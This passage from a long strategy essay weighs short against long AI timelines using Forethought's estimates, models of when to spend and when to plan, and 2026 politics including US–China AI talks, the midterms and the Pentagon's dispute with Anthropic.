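| Avoiding failures of reflection, or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
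| Product, as printed | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, but only the ratio between each one's figures for the two dates matters here. That ratio is 1.29 for Taylor (0.27 / 0.21) and 1.54 for MacAskill (0.068 / 0.044). If both scenarios were equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by 1.29 to 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario to prefer working on 2027.

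Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in her table. With the corrected figure, the future is worth about 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of 93% more. Her ranking of the three dates stays the same.

Taylor's reasoning about the concentration of power explains why the middle date does best in the top row. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other countries, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. Together these add about 19 percentage points of risk. China adds another five, from a 10% chance of the advantage and a 50% risk that extreme concentration follows. By 2045, the American contribution falls to about two points, but the Chinese one rises to 25. The total is lowest in between, when the danger of a sudden American coup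 has fallen and China is less likely to be ahead than in 2045.

Forethought says this kind of concentration is the main thing that lowers the value of short timelines, but the table only partly supports that. In the top row, the 2035 future is 5% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 8% better by MacAskill's. The differences are larger in the rows on values (14% for Taylor and 22% for MacAskill) and reflection (10% and 21%). Some of the difference in the values row comes from milder concentrations of power, such as rule by a hundred people. But Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the row on reflection.

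The assumption about near-best futures matters even more. Someone who cares only about avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes should multiply only the top two rows, because they count all futures that avoid these outcomes as equally good. The 2035 future is then only 4% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 6% better by MacAskill's, so almost any advantage in risk reduction would be enough to favour 2027.

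Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in their ranking. They had expected longer timelines to come out best, until they took account of China's growing influence. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank the short timeline first. But they stand by the method, and think anyone comparing timelines should ask what the future would be worth if takeover were avoided, as well as how far they could reduce the risk of takeover.

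### Where the choice changes

To choose a timeline, a planner has to combine these values with probabilities. Suppose a researcher can reduce takeover risk twice as much in 2027 as in either later scenario, while a funder can reduce it twice as much in either later scenario as in 2027. These ratios are invented, but they follow Forethought's view of who can do more when. With Taylor's values (and 0.157 for 2045), the researcher's leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.157 for 2045. The funder's is 0.21, 0.54 and 0.314. The table multiplies these figures by three sets of probabilities, with the chance of the 2045 scenario fixed at 20%.

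| Chance of 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Researcher's weights | Funder's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.084 / **0.162** / 0.031 | 0.042 / **0.324** / 0.063 |
| 35% / 45% / 20% | **0.147** / 0.122 / 0.031 | 0.074 / **0.243** / 0.063 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | **0.210** / 0.081 / 0.031 | 0.105 / **0.162** / 0.063 |

The researcher should plan for 2027 once its probability reaches about 31%, and the funder should do so once it reaches about 58%. So in the middle row the researcher should plan for 2027 even though 2035 is more likely, and in the bottom row the funder should plan for 2035 even though 2027 is more likely. With MacAskill's values, the thresholds are about 35% and 60%.

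A better forecast could change what the researcher does, because her switching point lies within the range that the evidence leaves open, from one in ten to one in two. The funder's switching point lies outside that range, so he doesn't need to follow the dispute over forecasts unless his own ratios are very different.

The ratios also change with time. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published its note in January 2026. Since then, Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, which raises the probability of the early scenario for anyone who trusts them. But only about half as much time is left to prepare, and many people will therefore have less leverage over that scenario than they had in January. Someone who would first need to find a job in government may have lost most of their leverage, while a policymaker already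 in office may have lost little.

### Reasons to plan early

The claim that short timelines are neglected can be stated mathematically. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses the mathematical version to compare AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort put into it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort before the deadline. A problem with an early deadline will receive less work in total, so each additional piece of work raises the chance of solving it by more.

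Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers made early AI only 0.22 times as likely as later AI. But they thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3) made additional work on early AI about three times as valuable as additional work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt then tried a model in which work on a problem attracts more work and the total keeps growing. In that model, work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay between the two results.

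The estimates were rough, and the result depends heavily on them. One colleague thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much effort, and using that figure in the first model makes early AI the less valuable target. Cotton-Barratt also drew the line between early and later AI at 2035, so his model can't be used to choose between 2027 and 2035. His most secure conclusion was that neither problem was hundreds of times more important than the other, so an unusually good opportunity on one timeline can be worth more than an ordinary one on the other.

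Delaney's *What timelines to act on* weighs other reasons to plan for short timelines against the reasons to plan for long ones. People can predict the next two years better than the next twenty, so work planned for short timelines is more likely to turn out to be useful. It is also easier to switch to long-term plans if AI develops slowly than to switch to emergency plans if it develops quickly. This is true for a policy researcher, who can start a new project in 2028, but less true for someone building a community, because ten years of growth cannot happen in the final two.

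A person's view of the overall danger can favor planning for either early or late AI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining risk to come from AI that arrives unusually early, and should work on reducing that risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI comes soon may see a real chance of success only if it comes late. Both are focusing on the timelines where their work could change the outcome.

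Delaney finds the case for planning for early AI arrival a little stronger and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. That date would be around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast from before the METR report, in the early 2030s on Ord's, and in 2027 on the latest forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

The rule is easy to use, but it summarises one person's judgement about leverage, and Delaney describes it as very simplistic. Strictly, people should add up an action's effects on every timeline, weighted by likelihood. He also thinks that people inside AI companies and key government offices should focus on timelines shorter than the 30th percentile, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. A reader of his essay proposed a table of kinds of work against timelines,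 so that anyone very uncertain could see which work has high leverage on every timeline. American government policy may be one example, since Delaney thinks it matters on nearly all timelines. In his other examples, policy work inside AI companies matters even on very short timelines, while work on Chinese domestic policy needs longer ones.

Planning for early AI is also a form of hedging, because people would be least prepared for AI if it came soon. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI safety do plenty of this hedging, and that some may have gone further and bet on an early date. He admits this is hard to know because nobody has a full picture of the work under way.

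### Work that takes years to pay off

In a 2014 paper on the timing of labour for the Global Priorities Project, Ord concluded that people should mostly put off detailed research on AI risk. His reason was what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing which work will help when a danger is far away. A decade of research might concern the wrong kind of AI or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

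Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's direction keeps it from going further the wrong way, and a skill learned sooner is useful for longer. Recruitment can grow exponentially, so an hour spent on it early could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also noted that some research has to happen in sequence, which is a reason to start before the deadline is close. He was least sure of this last argument, because the business examples he knew suggested that such work needs a head start of a couple of years at most.

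He recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth, skills and direction, and leaving most of the specific research for later. That made sense when a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. If AI research is automated in 2027, the same reasoning favors doing the specific research now, because the danger is close enough to study directly and a movement that doubles every few years will hardly have grown by then. If the date is 2045, much of the 2014 advice still stands. The paper is therefore more useful for understanding why different timelines need different work than for deciding what to do this year.

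By 2026 Ord was worried about the opposite mistake, that people would too readily abandon slow projects such as founding a research field, doing a PhD, training students or working their way up in government. His main example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to real influence. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years. If the book is worthless when transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

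The book is therefore still the better choice if it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project, since 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that when someone's best option, ignoring timelines, takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for them. He also acknowledges that quick work may deserve a bonus because so few people are doing it now. If the bonus doubles the quick project's value, the book has to be at least 2.5 times as valuable as the project would be without the bonus.

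The argument is sound, but the result depends on the forecast. Someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for the much shorter period before 2028, would count only 35% of the book's value. The book would then have to be almost three times as good as the quick project, even without a bonus for neglect, which is a high standard that some books would still meet.

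Ord draws his evidence that slow work can be worthwhile from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities and has since gained more than 10,000 members. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, in case AGI came first, but now considers it one of the best things he has done. These examples show how much slow work can achieve. They can't show that it was wise to count on having enough time, because we can only look back from a world where AGI didn't come first. They also come from unusually successful people.

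### When to spend the money

Funders face the same question in a simpler form, since they can spend money now or invest it and have more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Spending builds "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount achieves a great deal, and beyond some point more adds little. The model finds the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI's arrival.

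It recommended spending between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year for the rest of the decade, while Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3%. With a median date of 2030, the recommended rate was about 25% if making AI safe is easy and 35% if it is hard. With a median of 2050, it was about 15% if easy and 5% if hard.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if timelines are short and slower spending if they are long. The S-shaped curve may explain why. A funder on its flat lower part gains little from spending a bit more, and is better off saving until there is enough money to reach the steep part. But if AGI is likely by 2030, there is too little time to save, so the funder has to try to reach the steep part immediately.

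Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases in which the funder should act against its own forecast. Saving for a late AGI while expecting an early one made sense only occasionally. Success had to be very unlikely now but much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes had to be improbable, and influence had to be either unimportant or not much more expensive later. Spending as if AGI were near while expecting it to be distant made sense when research could not easily replace influence and influence would soon fade or become expensive. This looks quite realistic, because safety advocates have good contacts at today's leading companies and might lose them if other companies or governments took over the work.

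There are several reasons to doubt the recommended rates. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes no more than that. It assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it leaves out much of the case for funding a pause. The best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than simply spending each year's investment returns. In a separate model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with aggressive timelines. Its creator said that short timelines may call for faster spending if the model is correct, but added that it is not.

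Savings can be lost before they are spent, a risk that neither forecasts nor interest rates capture. More than half of the fortune that Cook and Corlouer counted as available to effective altruists belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of their publication. But a reserve can be very useful if there is a clear warning of AGI. When the model included an alarm six months before AGI, after which the funder could spend a tenth of the remaining money, the result improved by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money to spend, it improved by 56%. The alarm in the model gives the exact date of AGI, which no real report has done. A funder relying on a less precise warning needs to decide beforehand what would count as one and who could use the money at short notice.

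### Two ways for a plan to fail

Mowshowitz's test is hard to pass because a plan must need no more time than 2027 allows and also have a fallback if events come later. A pause treaty that would need five years of negotiation fails the first requirement on its own, but it might pass if laboratories agreed on pacing while the talks went on. Mowshowitz knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he concludes that people need more time. By his reasoning, a plan that meets the first requirement must include a way to slow AI down, or at least to survive until someone else does.

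A lab's safety team fails the second half if it drops all its long-term research, works until its staff are exhausted and has nothing prepared for 2029. So does a campaign that tells the public AI will definitely transform the world in 2027. Cotton-Barratt warned about this sort of message in 2017, saying that if a five-year deadline passes without incident, people will remember the false alarm and take less notice when the danger is real.

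The test ignores probabilities, which makes it too strict for individual projects. Ord's next book would fail the first half, and a month of emergency work on computer security might fail the second, yet both could be worth doing. The test works better for a funder's entire budget or a government's overall policy. A funder who paid only for PhDs would have no results if AI research were automated in 2027, and one who had spent everything by the end of that year couldn't fund any more work if that hadn't happened.

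## Which questions about the actors are already settled

If advanced AI comes early, planners will have less time but will know more about the people they have to deal with. This reasoning supports the second of the essayist's six beliefs, that many questions that were once open now have answers.

A planner can treat a question about the actors as settled if its answer won't change before the critical period, when people make the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out. The answer could still change later, so whether a question counts as settled depends on a forecast.

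Plans can be more concrete now that the actors are known. Ten years ago, people asked in general terms what the state should decide about AI and what it should leave to companies. For 2026, the essayist asks which decisions the Trump administration should make and which should stay with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI. This question is easier to work on because these people all have a record. Someone drafting a safety rule can ask whether this president would sign it and which companies already do what it requires.

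### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar method in 2022 and called it nearcasting. A nearcaster tries to answer the main strategic questions about transformative AI, assuming it will arrive in a world much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the result of the actual election.

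Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and nobody knows much about what happens inside them. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a less careful rival releasing one first. With these facts fixed, one can ask practical questions, such as what Magma should do with the extra months and when the system would be safe enough to use.

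He thought such scenarios were worth studying partly because they are the easiest to picture. They also leave the least time to react, so it helps to have thought about them beforehand. Repeating the exercise as the world changed would show which conclusions changed too, providing a little feedback in a field that gets hardly any. But he expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways in hindsight. He also acknowledged that his scenario was strange, because a world that has barely changed a year before transformative AI must then change extremely fast. He thought the real transition would probably be more gradual.

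A nearcast starts from a supposition, so Karnofsky could ask what Magma should do if transformative AI were a year away without believing that it was. The essayist goes further and predicts that today's leaders and companies will probably be the ones that matter. That prediction requires evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Does "likely" follow?

The forecast that the essayist borrowed from Kokotajlo made AGI more likely to arrive after Trump's term than during it. If the chance rises evenly from 25% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2029, it is about 38% when the term ends on 20 January 2029. Even if the whole increase came in 2028, the chance would only reach 50%, so in April 2026 the forecast did not support calling AGI "likely" during the term.

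On a more generous reading, the essayist claims only that the answers are likely "given short timelines". If this means AGI by the end of 2029, Trump would still be in office in 38 out of 50 cases, which does count as likely. But a plan based on that answer covers only half of the possible futures, and the planner needs something else for the other half.

The essayist also makes six claims, and each can be likely without all six being likely together. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%. The real figure should be higher, because the claims tend to be true or false together depending on the date. Still, a plan that needs all six to be true is much riskier than a plan that needs one.

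The essayist's claim about AGI arriving under Trump is easier to defend with the forecasts of November 2026 than it was in April, but only for people who already put a lot of weight on the shorter forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and Trump's term runs for another year after that. Anyone who trusts those forecasters can reasonably expect AGI under Trump. Ord's curve, however, gives only about a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029. If the AI Futures Project's estimate for the whole term were 65%, a planner who gave its view a weight of one third and Ord's two thirds would arrive at about 28%.

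### The leaders and the companies

Trump is due to stay in office until January 2029, though he turned 80 in June 2026 and might not finish his term. Even if he does, his policies could change. His administration allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its second-best chip to China under licence. In November 2026 it then stopped Chinese companies from getting around the remaining limits by renting better chips in overseas data centres, a restriction that planners might not have predicted that spring.

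His opposition to international rules has been steadier. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that he called superintelligence "almost completely good" at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. He said there that it needed careful watching, but that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

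Of the six answers, Xi Jinping is the most likely to stay correct. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and he faces no competitive election. He was 73 in 2026, so he could die or fall ill, but there is no set date by which he must leave office. He could easily still be in power in the early 2030s, years after Trump leaves office.

The claim that AGI will come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind looks sound for the next two years. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a newcomer would have to catch up with that. China's companies also lack chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), thinks they are probably "many years behind" in making their own, though he was defending American export policy at the time, so his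 estimate isn't neutral. Covering three companies makes the claim safer but less useful for planning. A plan that relies on Anthropic's safety commitments does not help much if OpenAI builds AGI first.

### The international order

The essayist's fourth answer is that the rules-based international order (the treaties and institutions through which states accept common limits) will be essentially non-functional. This is close to true for AI, because no global body has authority over the technology and Trump's position rules out American support for creating one. Xi has called for more cooperation and described AI development as a "symphony", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but China is also building its own organisation.

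*Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes the result as two rival blocs. The United States leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains and has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members, and it soon had 37.

The editorial also explains why these blocs are looser than those of the Cold War. Pax Silica is a political declaration that binds nobody, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days were discussing AI cooperation with Beijing. Washington and Beijing have extended their trade truce to January 2027 and set up a board to negotiate lower tariffs. "Non-functional" is therefore too strong. A planner may assume that the United States will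 not accept binding global rules on AI before 2029, but states can clearly still make narrower deals.

### Trust between Washington and Beijing

The fifth answer is that international trust and cooperation will be at a generational low. For AI, relations between the United States and China matter most, and they went better in 2026 than the essayist expected. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and planned to meet again in December. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that the September meeting was Xi's first state visit to Washington in 11 years.

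The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time. But afterwards each government published a list of results that included two on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

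The two governments agreed more closely this time than after their May summit in Beijing. Both claimed then to have achieved stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. However, this text says very little, which made it easier to agree on. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

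The details were still missing two months later. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should lead the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents, and how it would work and what it would cover remained unclear.

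Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would be the most important result of the year's talks, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement released after the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account says AI should stay under human control but does not mention military systems.

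According to the Czech article, it is also unclear whether human involvement would mean that a commander has to confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms the new agreement in its own words, a planner should treat it as one official's report of a conversation.

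The friendliness at the Shenzhen meeting did not extend to technology. The new chip restrictions came three days before it, and China threatened to retaliate. After returning home, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The two governments cooperated more in 2026, but there is little sign that they trusted each other more. The claim did badly because the essayist treats trust and cooperation as one thing. Someone who wanted a pause treaty, and had chosen a breakdown in AI talks as the sign that it was out of reach, would not have seen such a breakdown by the end of November.

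A lot of this cooperation depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. An incident channel with trained staff and written procedures would be such an institution, but neither government has announced one.

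### The midterm elections

The essayist's last answer is that AI politics in the United States will be tied to populism, distrust of big technology companies and worry about jobs. The midterm elections of November 2026 were a good test. The National Law Review reports that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites polls in which 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed that AI would hurt society. More than half in each state also called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

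Voters ranked AI near the bottom when pollsters asked them to compare issues. Less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in an October poll for the New York Times, and voters ranked them tenth out of eleven in a Gallup poll. Many voters seem to dislike AI but not to base their vote on it. That gives politicians a reason to criticise AI companies, but less reason to spend years on difficult legislation.

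The anger was most visible in votes on data centres, the large buildings that house AI chips. Most of the local ballot measures to restrict them passed. Of the successful measures, 21 were in Ohio, though opponents of data centres presented the results as a national revolt. The measures ranged from bans to zoning rules. The votes fit the essayist's claim about populism and distrust of technology companies better than the claim about jobs. Local restrictions are also a poor way to slow AI down, because companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions, for example, a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia.

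The elections also settled whether Trump would face a friendly or a hostile Congress, which the essayist had listed as an open question in April. Democrats won both houses, so from January 2027 they will chair the committees, decide what Congress debates and be able to compel companies to hand over documents. The National Law Review expects them to start with hearings on safety incidents and model testing. Senior House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report such incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

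Passing laws will be much harder. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. A safety bill therefore needs Republican support, or has to be attached to something Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill.

Democrats do not agree on a bill either. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee that oversees technology, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Other proposals would require AI companies to have a federal charter, as some banks do. The National Law Review rates narrower measures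 with bipartisan support, such as export controls on chips and online safety for children, as the most likely to pass.

The table shows what the result probably means for some of the main strategies.

| Strategy | Effect of the midterms | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audit rules | Easier: committees can demand test results without a new law, and Congress is much less likely to override state AI laws | A national law still needs 60 senators and Trump's signature |
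| Nationalised project | Harder: Democrats can refuse to fund it and can investigate the people running it | Trump might try to use powers he already has |
| Pause treaty | Little change: some Democrats want a pause, but only the president can negotiate a treaty | Trump opposes international limits, and approval would take two-thirds of the Senate |
| Pacing | Slightly easier: companies that go too fast can expect public hearings | Congress cannot order a slowdown over a veto without many Republican votes |

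The essayist thought a hostile Congress would make nationalisation infeasible. That is roughly right for a project that needs a large new budget, but less clear if the president takes more control of existing companies, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests he might try to do. The result has had less effect on diplomacy. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told a Chinese state newspaper that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

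This question was unusually easy to plan for, because everyone knew in April when it would be answered. An advocacy group could prepare one plan for each result and discard one in November. Barring deaths or defections that change a majority, a planner can treat Democratic control of both houses as a fact until a new Congress takes office in January 2029.

### If AI comes later

Ord's Forethought essay makes the opposing argument. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects the president, the main companies and the main technologies to be much the same as today. If it arrives in 2035, the winner of the 2032 election will be president. The leading AI companies may also be different, perhaps because a financial bubble burst and ruined the biggest spenders. The technology could have changed completely too, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine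 years before Ord was writing.

By 2035, some of today's policies may also have had time to backfire. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and it would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. Ord says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. AI might also have pushed unemployment above 10%, which would make voters support rules that no politician would propose now.

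Ord concludes that planners who take long timelines seriously should be more open to ideas that would not work today, less excited about ideas that depend on the details of today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please the people who now run companies and governments. The last recommendation is the hardest to reconcile with the essayist's advice. A group that softens its views to get a meeting at the White House does itself lasting harm for access that may end in January 2029.

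Ord claims only that plans fitted to today's actors lose value as the expected date gets later, not that they are worthless. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a plan written for the Trump administration is worth 100 if the critical period falls within Trump's term and 20 if it comes later, while a more general plan is worth 50 in either case. If the chance that the period falls within his term is 38%, as in the essayist's figures, the first plan has an expected value of 0.38 × 100 + 0.62 × 20, or about 50, roughly the same as the general plan. Its expected value is only 28 with Ord's 10% chance, but 68 with a 60% chance.

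### When to treat a fact as fixed

Let *p* be the chance that a fact will still be true when the plan depends on it. Let *G* be how much better a plan fitted to the fact does than the general plan if the fact is still true, and *L* how much worse it does if it isn't. By the same calculation, fitting the plan to the fact is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). In the example, *G* is 50 and *L* is 30, so the threshold is 37.5%.

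The threshold can therefore be well below 50%, and a planner can lower it further by hedging. If some extra work made the Trump plan worth 40 under a later president, instead of 20, *L* would fall to 10 and the threshold to about 17%. But *L* is huge for a plan that would do real damage if the fact changed, such as giving the White House permanent control of a powerful AI system because the planner trusted the current president. For such a plan, even a very likely fact may not be safe enough to rely on.

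*p* depends on the date when the plan needs the fact, which can be much earlier than the arrival of AGI. A group that wants Congress to investigate AI companies in 2027 can take the Democratic majorities as given even if it expects AGI in 2040. But it should also ask whether the result would last. A law that Congress passes in 2028 stays in force until a later Congress repeals it, whereas the next president can cancel an executive order on their first day in office.

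Today's institutions may work differently by the time AGI arrives, even if timelines are short. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* distinguishes two paths. On the first, AI speeds up its own development quietly inside the laboratories, and AGI arrives before the main decision-making institutions have changed much. On the second, AI transforms the economy first, so by the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a much bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. Today's polls and party positions would be a poor guide on the second path, even if the same people were in office.

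By this test, a planner can safely treat Trump's veto as settled for any bill Congress might pass before 2029, and today's three leading companies as settled for a safety standard meant to take effect in 2027. Good relations between Trump and Xi are enough to start an incident channel, but not to assume it will work in 2030. That would depend on officials in both countries writing its procedures and running it long enough to give the next president a reason to keep it.

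## Two meanings of high variance

The third belief on the essayist's list is that the future is high variance, a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can describe a world whose course is hard to predict because undecided events, such as wars and elections, could send it in very different directions. It can also describe a strategy with a wide range of possible results, good and bad, which people usually choose in the hope of a good one.

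The essayist means only that the world is hard to predict, which is not a reason to gamble. Suppose peace and war are equally likely. One plan has a 70% chance of success in peace and 10% in war, and another has a 45% chance in either. The first plan averages 40%, so the steadier plan is better, even though nobody can predict whether there will be peace or war. People can also gamble in a very predictable world, for example by buying a lottery ticket.

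The essayist lists several contingencies, unresolved events that change which strategies can work. The midterms have settled the one about Congress. Two others, a Chinese move on Taiwan and an attack by the US government on the country's leading laboratory, show how much a single event can change.

### A Chinese move on Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI. It has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. The factories need a constant supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and expertise, so a blockade could stop production even if the factories were undamaged. China would also struggle to run the factories if it captured them.

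Existing data centres would keep running during a blockade. Suppose the computing power of American laboratories is doubling every year and a blockade cuts off four-fifths of the new supply. After one year they would have 60% of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and after two years 40%. AI could still improve through better software. American laboratories would probably lose more than Chinese ones, because export controls already keep most of TSMC's best chips out of China. A blockade may therefore be more likely if the Chinese government expects to lose the AI race badly, since it would have more to gain from stopping the supply.

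Specialists disagree about how likely any of this is. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that the threat could become real within six years. Two years later William Burns, the director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered his military to be ready for an invasion by 2027 but had not necessarily decided to invade. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed American and Taiwanese experts for a report in early 2024. Most thought China could impose a quarantine on the island, but only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could carry out an invasion. Those answers are almost three years old and concern China's capabilities rather than how likely it is to use them.

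The planner's horizon matters as much as the yearly risk. If the chance of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan were 3% a year (an invented figure), it would be about 9% over three years and 26% over ten. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might reasonably treat a war there as an unlikely disaster, but someone planning for 2036 needs a plan that could still work if one happened.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

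The other contingency has partly happened. Anthropic's terms limit what the American military may do with its Claude models, and the Department of War wanted fewer limits. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the department wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation allowed the government to bar contractors, subcontractors and other suppliers from using Anthropic's products.

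Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, which the Constitution protects. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

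The two courts considered the same facts under different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it. The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It also disagreed with the California judge about the department's motive, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

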